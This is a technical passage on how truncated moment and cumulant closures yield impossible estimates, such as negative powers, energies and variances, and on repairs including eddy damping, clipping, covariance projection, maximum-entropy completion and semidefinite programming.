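In quantum optics, cumulant equations can describe a cloud of atoms in a beam of light, and a quantity at risk is the power of the light that gets through. The atoms absorb light and send it out again, and behind the cloud their light interferes with the original beam. If the beam has amplitude 1 and the operator $S$ stands for the field that the atoms add, the transmitted power is

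$$P=1+2\,\mathrm{Re}\langle S\rangle+\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle,$$

where angle brackets denote averages and $S^{\dagger}$ is the adjoint of $S$. This is the quantum version of the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. The truncated equations, however, compute $\langle S\rangle$ and $\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle$ as separate numbers, and their errors need not match.

Suppose a dense cloud blocks nearly all of the light, with $\langle S\rangle=-0.95$ and $\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle=0.92$. The true transmitted power is $1-1.9+0.92=0.02$. If the estimate of $\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle$ is 3% too low and everything else is exact, the estimated power is about −0.008. For a thin cloud with $\langle S\rangle=-0.1$ and $\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle=0.012$, the same 3% error changes a power of 0.812 by less than 0.0004. The estimate of the atomic quantity $\langle S^{\dagger}S\rangle$ has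 the same relative error in both cases. The estimated power is negative for the dense cloud because the true power is a small difference between large numbers, and even a good estimate of a quantity close to its physical limit can easily fall outside that limit.

### Turbulence and eddy damping

In turbulence, the zero-cumulant default failed at order three, and the attempts to fix it also show that validity and accuracy are different. The velocity of a turbulent fluid is a sum of waves of many wavelengths, and the energy spectrum gives the average squared amplitude at each wavelength. Because the equations of fluid motion multiply velocities together, the equation for the second moments contains the third moments, and the equation for the third contains the fourth. In 1941, Millionshchikov proposed closing the equations by setting the fourth cumulants to zero. This quasi-normal closure is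 dense tracking with $K=3$ in the terms used here. When Ogura solved the equations numerically in 1963, part of the energy spectrum became negative among the large eddies that carry most of the energy, in flows with weak viscosity.

Three interacting waves are enough to show the mechanism. Let their amplitudes $x$, $y$ and $z$ obey

$$\dot x=-2yz,\qquad \dot y=xz,\qquad \dot z=xy,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. These equations conserve $x^2+y^2+z^2$, the total energy up to a constant factor. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be the averages of $x^2$, $y^2$ and $z^2$, and let $T$ be the average of $xyz$. Suppose that the amplitudes have mean zero and no covariance with one another. With the fourth cumulants set to zero, $E[y^2z^2]$ becomes $YZ$, and so on, which gives

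$$\dot X=-4T,\qquad \dot T=-2YZ+XZ+XY.$$

Left to themselves, three such waves cause no trouble. One can check that $T^2-XYZ$ never changes, so if $T$ starts at zero, the product $XYZ$ can never fall below its starting value and no energy can reach zero. In a real flow, each wave also exchanges energy with many others. Suppose that these exchanges hold $Y$ and $Z$ at 1. Then $\dot T=2X-2$, and combining the two equations gives $\ddot X=-8(X-1)$, which describes an oscillation around 1. If $X$ starts at 3 and $T$ at 0, the solution is

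$$X=1+2\cos(\sqrt8\,t),$$

and it swings down to −1. When $X$ passes 1 on the way down, $T$ is at its largest, and it goes on draining energy from the wave after there is none left.

Orszag argued in 1970 that the fault came from leaving out the fourth-order cumulants. In real turbulence they limit the growth of the third-order cumulants, and without them $T$ becomes too large and lasts too long. He restored this effect by adding a term, called eddy damping, that makes the third-order cumulants decay. In the three-wave example, it changes the second equation to $\dot T=2X-2-\mu T$. The damping rate $\mu$ varies with eddy size, and Orszag took it to be proportional to the rate at which eddies of that size turn over.

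With $X$ starting at 3, the energy stays at or above zero if $\mu$ is at least about 1.22. A higher starting energy needs more damping, up to $\mu=2\sqrt8\approx5.66$, beyond which $X$ approaches 1 without overshooting from any start above it. So damping alone does not guarantee a valid spectrum. Later versions of the method added a second assumption, that $T$ adjusts at once to the current energies. Here that means $T=(2X-2)/\mu$, and therefore

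$$\dot X=-\frac8\mu\,(X-1).$$

The energy then moves steadily towards 1 and never becomes negative for any positive $\mu$, but its speed depends on $\mu$. With $\mu=10$ the wave takes ten times as long to lose its extra energy as with $\mu=1$. Both histories satisfy the requirement that energies be non-negative, so modellers set the strength of the damping by comparing the predicted spectrum with the one observed in real turbulence.

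## Repairing outputs afterwards by clipping and projection

Eddy damping prevents negative energies by changing the equations. Correcting the results afterwards is simpler. Clipping replaces an out-of-range number with the nearest permitted one, so a probability of −0.01 becomes 0 and a probability of 1.2 becomes 1. Projection does the same for a whole set of estimates, such as a covariance matrix, by replacing it with the nearest possible set. Neither repair can increase the error of the single number or covariance matrix it corrects, but both can make related estimates worse.

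### Why the repairs do not increase the error

Suppose a quantity with true value $t$ must lie between $a$ and $b$, and its estimate $x$ is above $b$. Since $t\le b<x$, replacing $x$ with $b$ reduces the error by $x-b$. The same argument works for estimates below $a$. For the three exclusive events, clipping changes the estimate from $-\tfrac2{27}$ to 0, which is the correct answer. For the sum of 50 squares, it changes the estimated tail probability from −0.000039 to 0 and reduces the error from 0.000086 to 0.000047.

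For several estimates at once, let the error be the sum of the squared differences from the truth. In a covariance matrix the sum runs over all entries, so each covariance counts twice. Let $A$ be the list of estimates, $T$ the truth and $P$ the permitted point nearest to $A$. Assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Since $T$ is permitted, so is $P+s(T-P)$ for every $s$ between 0 and 1, and no such point can be closer to $A$ than $P$ is:

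$$|A-P-s(T-P)|^2\ \ge\ |A-P|^2.$$

Expanding the left side, dividing by $s$ and letting $s$ shrink to zero gives $(A-P)\cdot(T-P)\le0$. It follows that

$$|A-T|^2\ \ge\ |A-P|^2+|P-T|^2.$$

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved.

Positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, because if two matrices both give a weighted sum a non-negative variance, so does any average of the two. It is also easy to find the positive semidefinite matrix nearest to an invalid estimate. One computes the estimate's eigenvalues, sets the negative ones to zero and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, as *Anderson Acceleration of the Alternating Projections Method* (Higham and Strabić, 2015) explains.

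The proof requires convexity. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, so its possible pairs of mean and variance lie on a curve, which is not a convex set. If the true mean and variance are 0.1 and 0.09 but the estimates are 0.5 and 0, the nearest point on the curve has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. Moving the estimate to that point increases its distance to the truth from 0.41 to 0.43. Using the second moment instead of the variance avoids the problem, because the possible pairs then satisfy $m_2=m_1$ and form a straight line segment. In general, realizable moments form a convex set because mixing two distributions averages their moments, but realizable cumulants may not form a convex set.

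### What projection does to the 0.9 matrix

The matrix with covariances of 0.9, 0.9 and a zero in place of the missing one has a single negative eigenvalue, $1-0.9\sqrt2\approx-0.273$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.07&0.80&0.07\\0.80&1.14&0.80\\0.07&0.80&1.07\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the circuit that produced this example, the true covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is 0.81. Projection reduces the total squared error from 1.31 to 1.17, as the proof requires. It also changes the estimated variance of $X-2Y+Z$ from −1.2 to 0.39, close to the true value of 0.42.

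However, the only wrong entry in the original matrix was the zero used for the missing covariance. Projection changes every entry, so the three variances and the two known covariances, which were exact, are now wrong. The variance of $X-Y$ rises from the correct 0.2 to 0.6, and the missing covariance moves only from 0 to 0.07.

The result also depends on the units. If we multiply $Y$ by a constant, project the new matrix and convert back to the original units, we can get a different matrix from the one we get by projecting directly.

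| $Y$ multiplied by | $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)$ | $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.30 |

Each of the three rows describes the nearest possible covariance matrix in its own units. Multiplying $Y$ by a large number makes errors in its variance count for more, so the projection changes the other variables instead. In a circuit or network, the scale of an intermediate value is often arbitrary. For example, a ReLU network computes the same function if we double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, but projection can produce different repairs for the two versions.

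### Higham's nearest correlation matrix

If the variances are known, one can rescale every variable to variance 1 before the repair and require the variances to stay at 1. The repaired matrix is then a correlation matrix, and the result no longer depends on the original units. *Computing the Nearest Correlation Matrix* (Higham, 2002) studies this problem for correlations between stocks. Invalid matrices arise in finance for much the same reason as in sparse tracking. *SIAM Conference on Computational Science and Engineering 2013 Preview* (Higham, 2013) lists the causes as incomplete data, data recorded at different times, and stress tests in which analysts change individual correlations by hand. A negative variance can then make later calculations fail.

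Higham's method starts from the invalid matrix and repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the correction from the previous round (zero in the first round).
2. Set any negative eigenvalues to zero, and record the change as the new correction.
3. Set the diagonal entries back to 1.

For the 0.9 matrix, the first round produces the projected matrix above and then resets its variances to 1. The reset makes one eigenvalue negative again, at −0.10, so more rounds are needed. The corrections ensure that the rounds approach the nearest correlation matrix rather than just any valid one. There is only one nearest matrix because the permitted set is convex.

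We can find the limit by hand here. By symmetry, the two known covariances end at the same value $a$, and the matrix is on the boundary of the valid set when the missing covariance is $2a^2-1$. Minimising the distance gives $4a^3-a-0.9=0$, so $a\approx0.743$ and the missing covariance is about 0.105.

The method still changes covariances that were exactly right. Higham and Strabić describe a variant that holds chosen entries fixed. If it keeps both values at 0.9, it can change only the missing covariance, which it sets to 0.62, the permitted value nearest to zero.

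| Repair | Known covariances | Missing covariance | Total squared error | $\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)$ | $\mathrm{Var}(X-2Y+Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| Projection | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Nearest correlation matrix | 0.74 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Same, known entries fixed | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

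Holding the known entries fixed reduces the total error by about 95%, although the variance of $X-2Y+Z$ is then less accurate than after plain projection. Sometimes no valid covariance matrix has the fixed entries. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ have correlation 1, and so do $Y$ and $Z$, then $X$ and $Z$ cannot have correlation 0. This problem arises only when earlier truncation has made the tracked covariances wrong, because if they were exact, the true matrix would be a solution.

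All these methods can take more computation than the estimate they repair. Computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors for $n$ variables takes about $10n^3$ operations, and Higham's method does this in every round. At width 256 that is about 168 million operations, compared with about 117 million for a whole layer of covariance propagation. In the linear circuit with 1,000 intermediate values, one round would take about 10 billion operations to repair a sparse estimate that took about 6 million multiplications. Higham and Strabić cut the number of rounds by at least half in their experiments by combining the results of several earlier rounds at each step. Qi and Sun's *A Quadratically Convergent Newton Method* converges faster still, but it does not extend to the version with fixed entries. Even with these improvements, repair takes far more computation than sparse tracking.

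### Linearity

Clipping a single variance takes much less computation, but it leaves the estimates used to compute that variance unchanged. An estimator that clips returns 0 for $E[(X-2Y+Z)^2]$, but if it expands the square and estimates each term separately, the terms still add up to −1.2. The same quantity now has two different estimates, so the estimator is no longer linear.

One could try to restore linearity by changing the missing covariance $c$ until the terms add up to zero. This requires $-1.2+2c=0$, so $c=0.6$. But the possible range is 0.62 to 1, and another weighted sum reveals the problem. With $c=0.6$, the variance of $X-1.8Y+Z$ is

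$$1+3.24+1-3.24-3.24+1.2=-0.04.$$

The coefficient 1.8 comes from the best prediction of $X+Z$ from $Y$, which is $1.8Y$. Clipping the variance of $X+Z-1.8Y$ to zero instead would have given $c=0.62$ and a valid matrix. The right weighted sum is easy to find with three variables, but with thousands, finding it means finding the negative eigenvalues, which is the computationally demanding step in projection.

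Projecting a covariance matrix as a whole does keep the variances consistent, because the variance of every weighted sum then comes from the same matrix. The same recipe fails for moment matrices of higher degree, where one moment appears in several places. Take the variable $u=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ from the order-three example. With its fourth cumulant set to zero, the moment matrix on $1,u,u^2$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&2\sqrt2\\1&2\sqrt2&3\end{pmatrix},$$

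and its eigenvalues are 1 and $2\pm\sqrt{10}$. Setting the negative one to zero changes the average of the constant 1 to 1.08. It also gives $E[u^2]$ two values, 1.68 where the matrix has $u\cdot u$ and 0.82 where it has $1\cdot u^2$. A proper repair has to search only among matrices in which these copies agree and the constant 1 has average 1. Such matrices also form a convex set, so the guarantee about total squared error still holds, but a single eigenvalue calculation no longer finds the nearest one.

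Christiano and colleagues call clipping "highly unsatisfying" and make three objections to it, one of which is the loss of linearity. They also object that it throws away all the information that went into the estimate. In the chains of variables with neighbouring covariances of 0.9, for example, clipping changes every negative variance estimate for an alternating sum to 0, whether the estimate was −0.6 or −78.2.

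Their remaining objection is that the clipped value is implausible because it lies exactly on the boundary of what is possible. The alternating sum would have zero variance only if the covariances that the estimator left out exactly cancelled the ones it included. Projection onto the positive semidefinite matrices has the same fault, since whenever it changes the matrix, it gives some weighted sum a variance of exactly zero. In the 0.9 example this sum is $X-\sqrt2\,Y+Z$, whose true variance is about 0.53.

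Christiano and colleagues run into the same problem with the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix is never negative, but the sum of only some of its terms can be. For three variables with variance 1 and correlations of $-\tfrac12$, the six terms are 1, three terms of $\tfrac14$ and two of $-\tfrac18$, which add up to 1.5. An estimator that computed only the last two terms would return $-\tfrac14$. Clipping this to 0 reduces the error, but it amounts to assuming that the other four terms add up to $\tfrac14$, when they add up to 1.75.

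### Bias in totals

Clipping at zero can only raise estimates, so it can bias a total even though it improves every term it changes. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.001 and that, across many networks, the estimates are −0.001 and 0.003 equally often. Their average is 0.001, which is correct. Clipping changes the −0.001 estimates to 0, which raises the average to 0.0015, 50% too high.

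If the true total of 1,000 such estimates is 1 and their errors are independent, the estimated total is typically off by about 0.06 without clipping and by about 0.5 with it, nearly all in the same direction. Clipping reduces the mean squared error of a single estimate, but for totals of more than seven estimates the bias outweighs this gain. If the errors are not independent, clipping may still help. For instance, if all 1,000 estimates were −0.001, clipping would change the total from −1 to 0, which is closer to the true total. It is safer to add up the unclipped estimates and clip only the total, which still keeps the total within the valid range.

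Projection has a similar bias. It adds a positive semidefinite matrix to the estimate, so it cannot lower the variance of any variable or of any weighted sum. The sum of the variances rises by the combined size of the negative eigenvalues. In the three-variable example, it rises from the correct 3 to 3.27. In a very long chain with neighbouring covariances of 0.9, projection makes the average variance about 16% too high.

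### Repairs in the middle of a run

Clipping the final output affects nothing else, but a repair in the middle of a run changes the input to every later step, and the proofs do not cover the accuracy of those steps. In Henry's 32-layer networks, even resetting the covariance matrix to its true value at every layer, which is better than any projection could do, made the final estimate worse.

Clipping a variance can also make it inconsistent with the same variable's covariances. In the order-three example, the estimated variance of $q=u^2-su-1$ was −6, and the estimated covariance of $q$ with $u^2$ is $2-8=-6$. If we clip the variance of $q$ to 0, this covariance should also become 0, but clipping leaves it at −6. If a later gate adds $q$ to $u^2$, the estimated variance of the sum is then $0+2-12=-10$, while the true variance is 32.

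In a ReLU network, zero is not even a usable replacement, so an implementation needs a small positive variance floor instead. Choosing the floor is awkward. Wu and colleagues give the Hermite coefficients of ReLU in closed form, and for $k\ge2$ they are

$$\hat\varphi_k=(-1)^k\,\sigma^{1-k}\,\mathrm{He}_{k-2}\!\left(\frac\mu\sigma\right)\phi\!\left(\frac\mu\sigma\right).$$

When the mean is zero, the coefficients with even $k$ grow without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, including $\hat\varphi_4$, which the fourth-cumulant correction uses. In the earlier example with $\kappa_4=0.1$, a variance of 0.01 gave an estimated mean output of about −1.6. Clipping the variance to a floor of 0.0001 would give about −1,700, and a floor of 0.000001 would give about −1.7 million.

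The damage is limited to neurons whose mean input is within a few standard deviations of zero. If the mean is 0.1 and the floor is 0.0001, then $\mu/\sigma=10$, and the Gaussian factor $\phi(10)$ makes the coefficient negligible. A higher floor avoids the extreme values, but it may overstate the neuron's variance. At a mean of zero, a floor of 1 makes the Gaussian estimate of the mean output 0.4, even if the input hardly varies.

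A floor can also apply to a whole matrix. Higham and Strabić describe a version of the nearest correlation matrix problem that requires the smallest eigenvalue to be at least some positive number $\delta$. Every weighted sum with coefficients $v$ then has a variance of at least $\delta|v|^2$. In a random ReLU network, the squared weights into a neuron add up to about 2, so if a layer's outputs had such a covariance matrix, every input to the next layer would have a variance of at least about $2\delta$. The floor removes the inconsistency between variances and covariances, but one still has to choose $\delta$.

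Clipping causes a different problem when the estimate is a training loss. Wherever the estimated loss is negative, the clipped loss is constant at zero, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent does not update the network's parameters. This could not happen in the distillation experiment of Wu and colleagues, because dense tracking at order two never gives a negative squared loss. Sparse tracking does not guarantee a nonnegative loss.

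For example, let a student with one adjustable number $a$ try to reproduce $Y$ by computing $a(X+Z)$, and let the estimator use the 0.9 matrix with its zero. The estimated and true losses are

$$1-3.6a+2a^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-3.6a+3.62a^2.$$

The true loss has a minimum of about 0.10 at $a\approx0.50$. The estimated loss is negative for $a$ between about 0.34 and 1.46. If training starts at $a=1$, the clipped loss and its gradient are both 0, so the student never changes. Its true loss stays at 1.02, which is slightly worse than always answering zero.

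Without clipping, training would continue to $a=0.9$, where the estimated loss reaches its minimum of −0.62 but the true loss is 0.69. With clipping, training that starts from $a=0$ and takes small steps stops at about $a=0.34$, where the true loss is 0.19, because the gradient happens to vanish before training has gone far towards the false minimum.

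## Repairs that fill in or constrain the missing information

Clipping and projection correct the results of setting untracked cumulants to zero. The alternative is to replace those zeros with values that fit the tracked statistics. This works well for covariances, and for some lists of pairs it takes no longer than filling in zeros. It is much harder for higher cumulants, where the most natural rule for choosing values often has no solution.

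### Maximum entropy completion of a covariance matrix

Maximum entropy completion fills in unknown statistics with those of the least structured distribution that fits the known ones. If an estimator knows the means, the variances and some of the covariances, that distribution is Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian vector of $n$ variables with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is

$$\tfrac12\log\bigl((2\pi e)^n\det\Sigma\bigr),$$

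so the missing covariances should make the determinant as large as possible. In the 0.9 matrix, with $c$ for the missing covariance, the determinant is $(1-c)(c-0.62)$. It is zero at both ends of the possible range and largest at the midpoint, $c=0.81$. The variance of $X-2Y+Z$ then changes from $-1.2$ to $-1.2+2(0.81)=0.42$.

Both numbers are exact for the circuit that produced this example, because $X$ and $Z$ share only $Y$ there. Other circuits have the same known covariances but a different missing one. If $X$ and $Z$ also shared their second noise term, $c$ would be 1, and if that term entered them with opposite signs, $c$ would be 0.62. The midpoint is off by at most 0.19, and no other guess has a smaller worst-case error.

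The derivative of $\log\det\Sigma$ with respect to a missing covariance is twice the matching entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$. At the maximum, the inverse matrix therefore has a zero wherever the original had a gap. Dempster studied this completion in *Covariance Selection* (1972). For Gaussian variables, a zero in the inverse means that two variables are independent once the values of all the others are known. The presumption of independence survives in this form, but it now applies to what remains of $X$ and $Z$ after $Y$ has explained its share. The resulting guess is

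$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right default, partly because other lines of reasoning lead to the same formula. For a chain in which the estimator knows only the covariances of neighbours, it extends to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_j,y_k)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y_j,y_{j+1})\cdots\mathrm{Cov}(y_{k-1},y_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_{j+1})\cdots\mathrm{Var}(y_{k-1})}.$$

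With variances of 1 and neighbouring covariances of 0.9, the completion gives variables $k$ steps apart a covariance of $0.9^k$. For five variables, the estimated variance of the alternating sum is then about 1.06 instead of $-2.2$, and that of the plain sum is 21.3 instead of 12.2. Unlike projection, the completion leaves the known entries unchanged and does not depend on units, since rescaling a variable multiplies the determinant of every candidate matrix by the same number.

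### A linear-time method for trees

Writing out all the missing covariances of $m$ variables would take about $m^2$ steps and cancel the saving from sparse tracking. Christiano and colleagues point out that when the known pairs form a chain, or more generally a tree (a pattern with no loops), dynamic programming gives the variance of a weighted sum in time proportional to $m$.

One way to do this is to pick any variable as the root and predict every other variable from its neighbour on the side of the root, its parent. If $p$ is the parent of $i$, the prediction has slope $\beta_i=\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_p)/\mathrm{Var}(y_p)$ and leaves a remainder of variance $r_i=\mathrm{Var}(y_i)-\beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_p)$. Under maximum entropy, the remainders are uncorrelated with one another and with the root. To find the variance of $\sum\alpha_iy_i$, start at the outermost variables and pass their coefficients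 inwards:

$$a_i=\alpha_i+\sum_{j\text{ a child of }i}\beta_ja_j.$$

The variance is $a_{\text{root}}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_{\text{root}})+\sum_i a_i^2r_i$, where the sum excludes the root. It cannot be negative if each known pair is possible on its own. For $X-2Y+Z$ with $Y$ as the root, $a_X=a_Z=1$ and $a_Y=-2+0.9+0.9=-0.2$, so the variance is $0.04+0.19+0.19=0.42$.

For trees, getting a valid answer takes no extra computation. In the earlier linear circuit with 1,000 intermediate values and 1,000 outputs, it takes about 5 million multiplications, slightly fewer than the 6 million needed for the same list of pairs when zeros fill the gaps.

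### Which lists of covariances have a completion

Other patterns can be harder to fill in. Suppose four variables of variance 1 form a ring, with covariances of 0.9 between $y_1$ and $y_2$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and $y_3$ and $y_4$, but $-0.9$ between $y_4$ and $y_1$. Each known covariance is possible on its own, but the four together are not. The covariances with $y_2$ require the covariance of $y_1$ and $y_3$ to be at least 0.62, while those with $y_4$ require it to be at most $-0.62$.

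Grone, Johnson, Sá and Wolkowicz (1984) identified the patterns for which this cannot happen. As before, draw a point for each variable and a line for each known covariance. If every fully known block is positive definite, a positive definite completion is certain to exist exactly when the graph is chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more points has a line joining two points that are not neighbours on the loop. They also showed that whenever positive definite completions exist, exactly one of them has the largest determinant. Laurent's *Matrix Completion Problems* surveys this problem and completion problems for other kinds of matrix.

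Trees are chordal because they have no loops. The graph of all pairs at most $b$ steps apart in a sequence is also chordal, and the tree method still works there if one predicts each variable from the $b$ before it. For other patterns, one could add pairs until the graph is chordal, but this can take many pairs. If each of $n$ variables appears in three pairs chosen at random, the number of extra pairs typically grows like $n^2$. A commenter on ARC's prize announcement had asked whether a small number of extra pairs is always enough, and suspected that it isn't.

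If an estimator uses the completion throughout a circuit, impossible rings never arise. When the completed matrix of the earlier nodes is valid, the order-two rules keep it valid at the next gate, as in dense tracking. The listed covariances are therefore entries of a valid matrix and have at least one valid completion, though finding one quickly is difficult.

Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, wrote both of ARC's prize questions as semidefinite programs, which search for a positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies a list of linear conditions. The method looks either for a completion or for a proof that none exists. Such a proof is an expression that is never negative but has a negative average under the known values. For the ring above, one example is

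$$\sqrt2\,(y_1^2+y_2^2+y_3^2+y_4^2)-2y_1y_2-2y_2y_3-2y_3y_4+2y_4y_1,$$

which uses only known pairs and has an average of $4\sqrt2-7.2\approx-1.54$.

ARC had asked for a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the precision, but Angell's grows with a power of it. To find a matrix that agrees with $m$ known entries to within $\varepsilon$, one version takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2+\min(nm/\varepsilon^2,\,m/\varepsilon^{5/2})$ steps. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first term alone is 10 billion, ten times the number of steps needed to compute the exact answer by ordinary matrix multiplication. A version that stores a compressed matrix replaces the $n^2$ with $n\sqrt m$. If one ignores constants and logarithms, it would take several hundred million steps for the same problem, still about a hundred times as many as the sparse estimate takes.

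### Where maximum entropy has no answer

Christiano and colleagues consider missing covariances a milder problem than missing higher cumulants, because an estimator can always track every pair of variables with a polynomial amount of computation. No similar fix is known for higher cumulants, and even maximum entropy can fail.

On the whole real line, a maximum entropy density with given moments up to order $k$ is the exponential of a polynomial of degree at most $k$. With $k=3$, a non-zero cubic term would make the density grow without limit on one side. The cubic term must therefore be zero, which leaves a Gaussian, whose third cumulant is zero. So a single variable with a non-zero third cumulant has no maximum entropy distribution at $K=3$.

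At $K=4$, consider a variable with mean and third cumulant zero. By symmetry the density must be proportional to $\exp(-ax^2-bx^4)$ with $b\ge0$. Integration by parts gives $2am_2+4bm_4=1$ and $2am_4+4bm_6=3m_2$, and eliminating $a$ leaves

$$3m_2^2-m_4=4b\,(m_2m_6-m_4^2).$$

The right side cannot be negative, because $m_4^2\le m_2m_6$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The fourth cumulant, $m_4-3m_2^2$, therefore cannot be positive.

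The uniform variable, with $\kappa_4=-1.2$, passes this test. Its maximum entropy completion has two peaks and a sixth moment of about 4.1, close to the true 3.86. But the two-sided exponential and Christiano and colleagues' example with variance 1 and $\kappa_4=100$ have no such completion.

In that example, the entropy can get arbitrarily close to that of a standard Gaussian but cannot reach it. Let the variable be nearly Gaussian with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise lie in a narrow band around $+L$ or $-L$, with equal chances. The rare values must supply a fourth moment of about 100, so $L=(100/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$. (The published version has 97 instead of 100 and puts all the rare values on one side, which would make the odd cumulants non-zero.) When $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, $L$ is 100, and the rare values add only 0.01 to the variance but about a million to the sixth moment.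 When $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, $L$ is about 316, and they add about ten million to the sixth moment. The entropy approaches its limit as the sixth moment goes to infinity, so maximizing entropy gives no usable estimate of $\kappa_6$. Restricting the variable to a bounded interval would give an estimate, but it would depend mainly on where the interval ends.

Events do not have this problem, because their values are bounded. Suppose that three events each have probability 0.3 and each pair occurs together with probability 0.05. The probability $c$ that all three occur could be anything from 0 to 0.05, and the order-two estimate is $-0.009$. Entropy is largest when

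$$c\,(0.2+c)^3=(0.05-c)^3\,(0.25-c),$$

which gives $c\approx0.003$. The factors are the probabilities of the eight possible combinations of outcomes. If only two of the pairs were known, the answer would be $P(A\text{ and }B)\,P(B\text{ and }C)/P(B)$, which has the same form as the product formula for covariances. Kuehn (2015), in *Moment Closure*, describes the same formula in models of epidemics on networks, under the name of pair approximation.

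Maximum entropy distributions are hard to compute for many events because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added event. Christiano and colleagues consider six variables for which the joint distribution of every five is known, but the sixth-order cumulant is not. A maximum entropy distribution exists, but they know of no way to approximate it in polynomial time as the number of variables grows. If the variables are events, the equation for the one unknown has 64 factors, one for each combination of events occurring or not. With thirty events, it would have about a billion.

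### Semidefinite programming over pseudo-expectations

A less demanding repair is to find only a pseudo-expectation. The estimator treats the unknown moments as free variables and searches for values that make the moment matrix positive semidefinite. The resulting pseudo-expectation is linear and agrees with every tracked value but, as the Motzkin example showed, it need not come from a real distribution.

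For $n$ variables and squares up to degree $2d$, the matrix has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows. Ten variables at $d=2$ need 66 rows and 1,001 moments, which is easy. A circuit with 1,000 nodes needs 501,501 rows and about 42 billion moments, and computing the eigenvalues once would take more than $10^{18}$ operations.

Usually many pseudo-expectations fit the tracked values, so the program returns a range of answers for any other quantity.

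| Quantity | Permitted range | Truth | With untracked cumulants at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X-2Y+Z$ in the 0.9 example | 0.04 to 0.80 | 0.42 | −1.2 |
| Variance of $q=u^2-su-1$ at $K=3$ | 0 upwards | 6 | −6 |
| Sixth moment of the uniform variable at $K=4$ | 3.24 upwards | 3.86 | −3 |
| Probability of three exclusive events together | Exactly 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

The last row also uses the fact that the indicator $b$ of an event satisfies $b^2=b$. The average of $(AB)^2$ therefore equals the average of $AB$, which is 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $AB\cdot C$ must then also be 0, so this row needs no default value.

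The other rows need a further rule to select one answer. Without one, Angell's programs accept any matrix that fits. Taking the lower end of each range separately would break linearity, because the lowest variance for $X-2Y+Z$ requires $c=0.62$ but the lowest for $X-Z$ requires $c=1$. Staying as close as possible to the zero-cumulant default gives one consistent choice, but when the default is impossible, this choice lies on the boundary and would give $q$ a variance of 0, as clipping does. Maximising the determinant works for covariances but fails for $q$, because the determinant of the moment matrix, $2+\kappa_4-s^2$, grows without limit as $\kappa_4$ increases.

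ARC also reported a theorem of Eric Neyman that limits how consistent a fast estimator can be. It concerns estimators that receive one proof that an expression $f(x)$ is non-negative for every $x$. Unless P = PP, no fast estimator can use that proof to keep its estimate of $f(x)$ non-negative for every $x$ while also meeting ARC's other requirements. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible inputs make a given circuit return true, and hardly anyone expects those to have fast algorithms. A weaker goal, which ARC now sets for the variances of weighted sums, is to make the estimate of $f(x)$ non-negative when the estimator receives a separate proof for that particular $x$. The estimator would start with a completion that might be invalid and revise it with each such proof. Its estimates would be linear for a fixed set of arguments, but each new proof could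 change them.

### Closures that always match a real distribution

An estimator can also avoid impossible outputs by using only explicit probability distributions. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, used either from the start, as in dense tracking at order two, or only when the higher cumulants give an invalid result.

The Gaussian approximation discards all cumulants above order two, which can add more error than it prevents. It improves the estimated variance of $q$, but for the ReLU neuron with a skewed input, the Gaussian output variance is more than twice as far from the truth as the invalid negative one. A fallback that operates only when something goes wrong still has to drop the third cumulant as well as the fourth.

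Christiano and colleagues object to letting an estimator ignore more information to be safe. Suppose that $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ have mean zero, and that $A$ and $B$ have covariance 1, as do $C$ and $D$. The partition formula then suggests an average of 1 for $ABCD$. An estimator could be safe and return 0, the product of the means, but the covariances are a good reason to expect a different value. If an estimator may ignore them, it could end up ignoring nearly all the information it has.

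A more flexible family keeps more of the information. Bronstein and Koeppl set out conditions for a principled closure: its distributions must be defined on the values that the variables can take, with as many parameters as there are tracked moments, and small changes in the parameters must be able to produce any small change in those moments. A gamma distribution that one can shift and reflect has three parameters, enough for a mean, a variance and a third cumulant. Its fourth cumulant is

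$$\kappa_4=\frac{3\kappa_3^2}{2\kappa_2},$$

which always satisfies the lower limit on $\kappa_4$. For $u$ it gives exactly 12, and the variance of $q$ comes out as the correct 6. This is no accident, since the square of a Gaussian has a gamma distribution. For the earlier two-valued variable that shares its first three cumulants with a gamma distribution, the formula gives 1.5 instead of $-1$.

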